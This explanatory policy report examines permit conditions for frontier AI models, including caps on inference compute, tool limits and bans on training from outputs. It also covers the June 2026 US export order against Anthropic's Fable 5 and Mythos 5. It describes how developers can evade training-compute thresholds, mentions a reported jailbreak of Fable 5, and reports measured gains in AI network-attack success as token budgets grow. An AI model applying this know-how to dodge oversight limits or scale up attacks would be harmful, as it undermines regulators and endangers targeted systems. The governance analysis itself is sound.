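# Permit conditions on inference compute, tool access and training on model outputs

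## What a permit condition is and why training limits leave a gap

A permit, or licence, is permission from a public authority to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Licensing laws use thresholds to determine who needs a permit, such as anyone running a power station above a certain size. A permit condition is a duty or limit that the holder must comply with for the permit to stay valid, such as a cap on the smoke the station may emit in an hour. The authority applies the threshold before the station opens, while the owner must meet the condition for as long as the station runs.

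Governments that regulate the most capable AI models have so far relied mainly on thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model. A stricter licensing regime would cap that amount. Both approaches are based on training, but a model can still gain ability afterwards. Its operator can let it compute for longer on each question, connect it to more software and equipment, or use its answers to train another model.

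### Training, inference, tools and distillation

A language model is a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the model predicts text well. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one.

Engineers measure the amount of computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. FLOP per second measures a rate, and even careful policy writers confuse the two. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the threshold in California's vetoed bill SB 1047 as 10^26 operations per second, although the bill set it as a total number of operations. A permit with the same error would limit the speed of a data centre instead of the size of a training run.

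An operator can use extra inference compute on a question in two ways, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls sequential and parallel. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In parallel scaling, it produces many separate answers, and a program picks one by majority vote or by scoring them.

A scaffold is software around a model that lets it plan, keep notes, call tools and work in repeated steps. Tool access is the model's ability to act through other software or equipment, such as a browser, a code runner or a laboratory robot. A model alone can only write a program, but with a scaffold and a code runner it can also run the program, read the error message and try again. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains some of the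 teacher's ability for less than training it from scratch would cost.

### Model A

An invented model, Model A, gives these quantities a size. It has 100 billion active parameters, meaning those that take part in producing each token (some designs leave most of their parameters idle at any one step). Its developer spent 10^25 FLOP on training it. By the approximations that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use, running a model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training costs about 6, because the step that corrects the parameters takes roughly twice as much work as the step that makes the prediction. For Model A that gives:

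- cost of one generated token: 2 × 10^11 FLOP
- tokens of training text: 10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^11), or about 1.7 × 10^13
- generated tokens that cost as much computation as the training did: 10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^13

Fifty trillion tokens is far more than one customer could want, but a service with a hundred million users, each drawing 10,000 tokens a day, would use that many in 50 days.

The figure for compute per token is a minimum because it leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that uses the earlier text. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. In a design with 80 layers and an attention output 8,192 numbers wide, a text of 100,000 tokens would add about 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP to every new token, increasing the figure by two-thirds. For short texts, the addition is negligible.

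### More inference in place of more training

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how extra inference affects rules based on training compute. He starts from earlier studies suggesting that ten times more inference on a task often improves performance as much as three to ten times more training. His rule of thumb is to add 0.7 to the exponent of the training compute, written as a power of ten, for each tenfold increase in inference. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference, the exponent becomes 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8. The model might therefore perform like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP, although its training compute is below both the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and the 10^26 threshold in US state laws.

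Model A's training compute is one-tenth of the state threshold. By Ord's rule, its operator could make up the difference by using about 27 times the usual inference compute, though the underlying studies give a range of 10 to 100 times.

Some measurements support the rate. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) includes data from a mathematics benchmark on which sampling ten times as many answers helped as much as using five times (about 10^0.7) the training computation. But the two papers agree partly because both draw on the same 2023 analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson, so they are not independent estimates.

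Ord adds that many ways of spending inference reach a plateau, which matters when choosing a number for a permit. Past the plateau, more inference does not help without further research, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference might waste most of it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that for most abilities the gains level off at 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference, which replaces about 100 times more training. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. On those figures, Ord's example of a ten-thousandfold increase is plausible for mathematics and code but doubtful for general ability.

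These rates come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and the plateaus were already moving then. Ord's example is OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. A regulator in 2026 should conclude from this work that the exchange exists and has limits, but should measure the rate again for the model under review.

Pistillo and Villalobos point out that extra inference makes every interaction more expensive, so developers may find it a poor way to get around a threshold. That holds for a developer who raises inference on every question, but not for one who does so on only a few. A 1,000-token answer takes Model A 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Using a million times as much compute on a single assignment, or a billion tokens, takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 0.002% of the model's training compute and too little for anyone to notice in the company's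 total.

A legislature might add inference to the threshold, roughly as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend. They would convert inference above the usual level into its training equivalent and add it to the model's total. Ord sees a serious problem with any threshold that includes inference. A training threshold identifies dangerous models, but a threshold that included inference would depend on how each user runs the model, so the same model could be above it one day and below it the next. This is a good objection to thresholds, but it has much less force against permit conditions, which already govern conduct.

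### Other routes around a training threshold

Extra inference is one of four routes that Pistillo and Villalobos described in February 2025. Lawmakers have since closed some of the others, at least in part.

| Route | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Does the law count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further | A general gain becomes detectable at about 15% of the original training computation | Yes, in the EU and in the US state laws |
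| Model reuse, including distillation | Uses a trained model to teach a new one | Up to about 10 times less training | EU guidelines add the original model's computation; the state laws have no such rule |
| Model expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model, then trains those | 20–76% less training | Probably, in both, but with no adjustment for the saving |
| Extra inference | Spends more computation on each request | 100–1,000 times more inference replaces about 100 times more training | No |

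The tenfold figure for model reuse is rough, since it mixes student models that are ten times smaller than their teachers with student models that need ten times fewer training steps. New York's original law treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself, but the legislature removed that clause in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, by contrast, count the computation behind the original model in deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

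Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer who trains a large teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the small student model. The US state laws partly block this, because a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a model above the threshold, whether or not it releases that model. The student can still fall outside the definition.

Distillation can also make a temporary gain from inference permanent. Ord illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for the board game Go. The system used extra inference to search many moves ahead, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search found. The improved network guided a stronger search, and the cycle repeated. By the end, the network with search had a playing strength of 5,185 on the Elo scale, while the best humans are in the low 3,000s. The same network without search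 scored 3,055, about the level of a professional, although it had started with no knowledge of Go. Ord left open whether the cycle would work as well for language models. If it does, a developer can pay for heavy inference once, during training, and sell a student model that performs well without it.

The table doesn't cover scaffolds and tools. Pistillo and Villalobos mention scaffolding only as a subject for further research, and neither their paper nor Ord's gives a rate for converting tools into training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan nevertheless count scaffolding, along with the computation used to run a system, among the growing sources of its abilities and risks. A limit on tools therefore has to specify the tools, because it can't be expressed as a number of FLOP.

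### What the laws count today

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines three threshold regimes: the EU AI Act, the revoked US Executive Order 14110 and a non-binding UK code of practice. None of them attaches an obligation to inference. The comparison omits the US state laws, which are the newest threshold regimes.

California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take effect on 1 January 2027. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. None of them counts or limits inference.

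They do touch on how a company runs its models, which one would not expect from Ansari's verdict on the older regimes. A large developer must review its safety measures before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally", and must normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are duties to assess and report, so a developer that meets them may run the model as much as it likes. The developer of Model A, which is at a tenth of the threshold, has none of these duties for that model.

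New York and Illinois also come close to a permit. From January, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state. In New York the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, which makes it a registration. The original New York act also barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the March amendment removed that ban, as Cooley notes.

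The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A recital counts all compute meant to improve the model "prior to deployment", including compute used to generate synthetic data. The total therefore includes inference that produces training material but not inference that serves customers. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the Commission can also decide to classify a model as posing systemic risk, regardless of its training compute. It could do so with Model A, whose training compute equals the threshold but does not exceed it. The developer would then have to evaluate and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, but would face no fixed limit on inference.

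Growth in training runs can close the gap if the law sets a threshold that only triggers duties, but not if it caps training. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and Ball and Ramakrishnan grant that such growth makes a threshold less likely to miss the strongest models. Under a cap, developers cannot legally train beyond it, so extra inference, better tools and distillation become the main ways left to improve a product.

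### Three kinds of condition

Permit writers can address each of these gains with a different kind of condition. They can address the gain from added computation by capping inference. A per-task cap limits the computation or tokens a model may spend on one assignment, to reduce the gain from longer reasoning and repeated sampling. An aggregate cap limits all the inference a system, company or country may run in a given period, which limits the total work the model can do.

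Restrictions on tool access are meant to limit the abilities a model gains when it can act, through a browser or a laboratory robot, as well as write. An output-training ban forbids using a model's outputs to train other models, and is meant to keep its abilities from passing to a successor. The ban has to be a separate rule because producing the outputs takes little compute. Generating a trillion tokens with Model A takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the compute used to train it, and an aggregate cap on inference compute loose enough for a commercial service would allow that.

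## Finding the legal power to attach conditions to a model

An authority that wants to cap inference compute, restrict tools or ban training on a model's outputs first needs legal power over the company that runs the model. It can seek a new statute, use an existing law, negotiate an undertaking with the company, or rely on a treaty implemented in national law. In June 2026 the United States government issued an export-control order against two AI models, and within three weeks it had replaced the order with a negotiated undertaking.

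### Where the power could come from

A new statute is the best legal basis for permit conditions because the legislature can define inference, set penalties and provide an appeal. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, LawAI surveyed US agencies' existing powers and concluded that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. The drawback is delay, which LawAI put at many months or even years.

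Existing law is quicker to use but fits the purpose badly. Under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry, a president might in theory allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet licence requirements. LawAI calls that unprecedentedly aggressive, and when it wrote, no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Officials routinely use export-control law, but it covers only transfers abroad or to foreigners, so an inference cap based on it could limit what an American company runs for a customer in Lyon but not for an American in Ohio.

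An undertaking needs no statute and can cover whatever the company will accept. It binds only the company that gives it, and unless it is a contract, officials can enforce it only by threatening to use some other power. If several companies agree to limit what they supply, they risk an antitrust case. The Defense Production Act offers a defence for agreements that the president approves, and LawAI suggests that companies could use it to build a voluntary "pseudo-licensing regime". The version of the Act that LawAI describes ran only to September 2025, so anyone relying on it has to check whether Congress renewed it.

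A treaty holds foreign rivals to the same limits, which addresses the complaint that a cap only sends customers abroad. It is probably the slowest route, and it usually needs a statute as well, because a treaty binds countries, which must then bind their own companies. The United States did this for the chemical weapons ban through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

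On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its model Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block the hacking abilities that had led the company to hold Mythos back from wide release. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company must now apply for "an individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). That included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

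In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another company had told officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. The two sides disagree about most other details. An administration official said the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release but could not persuade it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. David Sacks, a former White House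 AI adviser, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which had revealed minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the letter gave no details of the concern. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

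After almost daily talks, Lutnick ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June, but only for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first even though Anthropic had thought it too risky for the public, presumably because officials could list everyone who would get it.

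On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Reuters saw the withdrawal letter, and its report appears in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had agreed:

- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively
- to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
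- to inform the government of any malicious activity

These undertakings are the closest the episode came to permit conditions, but their published wording has no figures, deadlines or penalties, and it leaves "malicious activity" undefined. If Anthropic broke them, the obvious sanction would be another letter. The undertakings do extend to future models, which the order of 12 June did not clearly cover.

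### Whether remote use of a model is an export

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations allows the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Both apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers.

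A Fable 5 customer sends a request to Anthropic's servers and gets text back. The model's weights, the parameters that make it up, never leave the servers. Of the possible controlled items Rozenshtein considers, the weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would reach only the people who handle them, which in practice means Anthropic's foreign engineers, possibly including some the company needed to fix the problem.

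The text a model writes might also count as controlled technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Some output that helps with a cyberattack could meet that definition. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, objects that Lutnick aimed his letter at the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their outputs would help anyone make.

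The order went further and treated any access to the running model as an export. That contradicts the department's past positions. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

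The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the government will respond by pointing to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. On this argument, if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, access gradually transfers the technology. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the regulations do not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive as long as distillation is also laborious.

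The order was also broader than its stated ground, the rule on military intelligence, which names particular countries. The order covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. It probably is for a model's weights, but the case looks weak for access to the model, and caps on inference and limits on tools are conditions on access. Sanctions law may not be a better fit. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", a term that arguably covers a model's outputs, according to the Harvard Law Review.

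### What a letter to one company can require, and who can review it

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that certain transactions now need a licence. BIS has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that Lutnick's letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, the State, Defense and Energy departments take part in reviewing licence applications.

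The letter only imposes a licence requirement. Any conditions would come with the licence, in which BIS can limit who uses an item and for what. In the June case, BIS apparently never issued a licence. Lutnick exempted some users and then withdrew the requirement, so the case provides no example of the conditions BIS would attach to a running model.

It produced no court ruling either. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger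 must therefore mainly argue that the department exceeded its powers, as Legion claimed, or violated the Constitution.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding of risk, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the fault, and what would have to change before the department lifted the requirement. Anyone drafting a permit condition could use these questions as a checklist. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", but the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) gives no test that another developer could apply.

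### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump issued an executive order for a voluntary framework. Developers could give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, as quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026).

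The clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into that section. It doesn't change their powers under other laws, including the one Lutnick cited.

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

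No published order required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight. Kessler made this connection in July, when a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the executive order. In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework and declined to publish it.

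### A needed power used early, or licensing without rules

There is a reasonable case for what the department did. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed, the government could not wait for Congress. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until national security agencies had hardened their own systems. The controls lasted 18 days. The law professor Théodore Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode* (2026), thought the controls might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern, though they might also have been misguided or disproportionate. Anthropic had argued that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it, as Jeremy Kahn reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

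The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, instead sees this as de facto licensing. It argues that without public criteria, officials could give one political party early access to a new model and refuse the other. Critics also point to the choice of Anthropic as the target. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

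Both readings could be right, since a government can have good reason to act and still act without rules. Most of the evidence of danger is not public. The lack of rules is easier to establish, because the department acted without published criteria or a prior hearing, under a statute that Congress had not written to govern access to AI models. Even the critics want the government to have some such power. Anthropic supports a statutory process for blocking unsafe deployments, and the Center for American Progress would consider a temporary power to restrict models, with court review.

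### What the pending bills would authorise

Two of the House members who questioned Lutnick introduced bills in July. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026). Senate leaders are negotiating a draft, which Alina Maria Stan describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a ban, which they summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

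| Proposal | When officials could act | What they could do to a model in use | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills ten people | Slow it, cut its computing power, disable an ability, suspend accounts, shut it down | In the House since July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend it, or restrict it by user, purpose or channel of access | In the House since July 2026 |
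| Senate draft | On judging a model unsafe | Unclear; the reported power is to block release | No text published by mid-September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | From enactment | Monitor it and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities | Introduced in September 2026; not law |

Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends, on 3 January 2027, lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

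Lieu's bill comes closest to an inference cap. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to build in graduated controls, including ways to slow a model's inference rate or reduce its computing power. The controls are meant for use when there is evidence of a credible risk, and the bill sets no everyday limit. The power to order their use begins only after an incident. The June jailbreak would probably not have qualified, since Fable 5 had neither escaped control nor caused harm on the scale required. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but would face fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order.

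Obernolte's bill deals with many of the complaints about the June letter. The Secretary of Commerce would have to describe the danger, state the criteria for ending the order and identify any corrective action that would remove the risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could get a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. But except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The June episode lasted 18 days, so under the bill it would have ended before a judge could consider most objections.

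The bill would also make this procedure the only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to use export law by arguing that diversion to foreign military intelligence is a separate ground for restriction. An order restricting a model would extend to later models trained substantially on its outputs. The bill would prevent states from enforcing new developer duties on risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, which could displace much of the state legislation on frontier models.

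Neither House bill would cover Model A. Obernolte's applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Model A's total. Lieu's applies to systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and rents for $2.50 an hour, training Model A costs about $17 million. Its operator could therefore multiply the inference compute used on each task without becoming subject to either emergency power, although Lieu's bill lets officials change its definitions by rule.

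The Senate draft would create a duty to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a release. The power to block a release applies only at the time of release. Unless the final text lets officials attach conditions to an approval, they could not use that power to control how much inference or which tools the model gets afterwards.

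The Sanders and Casar proposal would create a permanent regulator for every stage of a model's life, and pause advanced development until the regulator had rules and a review process. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. It would also be US policy to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to stop anyone from developing superintelligence abroad.

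### A condition the holder cannot apply selectively

American users lost both models along with everyone else, even though Lutnick's order did not apply to them, because Anthropic could not reliably tell who was American. Checking location would not have been enough, since the order covered foreigners inside the United States. Checking passports would not have been enough either, because the regulations exempt foreign citizens who are lawful permanent residents. Business customers made it harder to identify users. Many had built the models into internal tools and automated agents, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee's indirect use through such a system could also count as an export.

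The partial release on 26 June avoided the problem because it named organisations and expressly included their foreign employees. Anthropic therefore had to identify the customer's account but not the user's nationality.

A condition should depend on facts that the permit holder already records. For billing, a provider records which account sent a request, through which channel, and how many tokens it used, so it can easily apply a token limit to selected accounts. A ban on use for military intelligence is harder to apply selectively because customers can lie about their purpose. Orders under the FRONTIER Act that restricted a model by purpose would have the same weakness.

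If the authority needs a fact that the holder does not record, the permit should allow time to collect it and specify what happens to unchecked users in the meantime. A clause might read: "The holder shall apply this limit to the listed accounts on notice, and to all other accounts within 60 days." Unchecked users would then keep their access for up to 60 days, and the authority would accept the risk. If it cannot accept that risk, it should openly order a full shutdown and justify it as one.

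## Capping the computation spent on one task

Providers already count tokens for billing, and companies that rent out AI agents (models that work in a scaffold) offer per-task caps. Customers want these caps because they protect a budget. A cap imposed by a permit is harder to enforce because it has to work even when a customer wants the extra computation and will rearrange the work to get it.

### The unit

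Software from the company Docker lets customers cap an agent's run in money, tokens or working time, according to Docker's *Budget*. A regulator could also set a cap in FLOP.

Working time is the weakest of the four because ten agents that work side by side for an hour count as using only one hour, and faster chips fit more computation into the same hour. A cap on spending is also flawed because the permit holder sets the price. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a cap that measures spending at public list prices, so a company that halved its prices would double the usage that every cap allows. Anthropic does not offer the cap for a model without a list price, and a developer's internal models would not have a list price.

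FLOP are the closest measure of what the condition should limit, but an inspector cannot find them on a bill. The holder has to calculate them, allowing for how the computation used by attention changes with the length of the text. Tokens are a simpler measure, but larger models use more computation per token, so the permit has to set a separate limit for each model.

A token limit also needs a counting rule, which can matter more than the size of the limit. At each step of an agent's work, the software sends the whole history back to the model. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The total is 100,000 if each token is counted once, but about 5 million if the count includes everything the model reads and writes at every step.

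Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes another of the company's caps, which counts each token once. Researchers tend to count a token every time the model processes it. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) counts stored text that the model rereads. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts all input, output and reasoning. If a regulator took a limit of 5 million tokens from such research and the permit holder counted each token once, the agent in the example could take 5,000 steps instead of 100.

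### What counts as one task

Under Anthropic's task budgets, one task is everything the model does in response to one message from the user. Tool results belong to the same task. A new message starts a fresh budget, even if it contains only the word "Continue." Customers who shorten the history with their own software have to tell the server how much of the budget they have already used, because the server keeps no record. The budget is only advisory. The model receives a countdown and adjusts its work to fit, but it can overrun.

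Anthropic's session budgets are stricter. The platform checks spending before each request to the model and sends no more once the session reaches its limit, so the overrun is at most one request per agent. But the customer can raise the cap at any time, and each new session gets its own cap. In Docker, too, a new session "starts a fresh budget", and restarting the server clears the count.

These products define a task by a user action, which the user can repeat to start a new task. A permit should instead define a task as all the work that serves the same purpose for the same customer. The permit holder cannot observe a purpose directly, so the condition should list signs it can observe, such as shared files, the same target computer system, or text copied from earlier outputs. Requests that share any of these signs would count as one task unless the holder has recorded a reason to separate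 them.

The cap also has to cover parallel attempts and sub-agents, which are helpers that a main agent starts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 long, automatically scored tasks, including a formal proof and a browser exploit. Each agent ran a 27-billion-parameter model for 12 hours. Ten teams of ten agents that shared notes scored 27% higher on average than the best of 100 agents working alone. At equal cost, the teams also beat a frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol, on four of eight tasks. A separate cap on each agent would miss all of that gain. Counting agents together is practical, since Anthropic's session budgets already apply to all the agents in a session combined.

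### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose Model A has a 2% chance of completing a network attack in one attempt, and the cap allows ten attempts per task. The chance of success is then 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A customer who submits the same job as ten separate tasks gets 100 attempts, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

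Stronger models need far fewer attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 67% for GPT-5.5 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview. For models this capable, a cap has to cut each attempt short as well as limit the number of attempts.

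The formula assumes that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. But a model can also average 2% by succeeding 10% of the time on one job in five and never on the others. A hundred attempts at each job would then succeed on about 20% of jobs, not the 87% that the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues saw gains flatten in this way when 50 agents working alone achieved at least 81% of the improvement that 100 achieved. A regulator who does not know which pattern applies should use the formula, because it gives the higher estimate of risk.

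It also assumes the customer can recognise a success. A hacker knows when a password works, and a computer can check a formal proof, but picking the best of 100 medical opinions takes a doctor. McFadyen and colleagues tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Letting models answer repeatedly raised the score by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they did not, though even the 9 points include right answers that a model later abandoned.

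### How success rises with the budget

AISI has published the most useful measurements for setting a cap, mainly on hacking. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports AISI's tests with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven models on two simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no plateau.

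McFadyen and colleagues then compared fields, using 12 models and seven benchmarks. They counted a model as still improving if, when the budget ran out, its score was rising by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Still improving at the largest budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | No; all six models levelled off within 16,000 |
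| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | All six models |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | A few models |
| Short hacking tasks | Up to 50 million | Not given | All ten models |
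| The Last Ones (network attack) | Up to 100 million | Not given | Three of five models |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and varies widely between models. All the plateaus also depend on the method. The researchers used one simple scaffold and regard their results as a lower bound, so a customer with a better scaffold might keep gaining from more computation after theirs levelled off.

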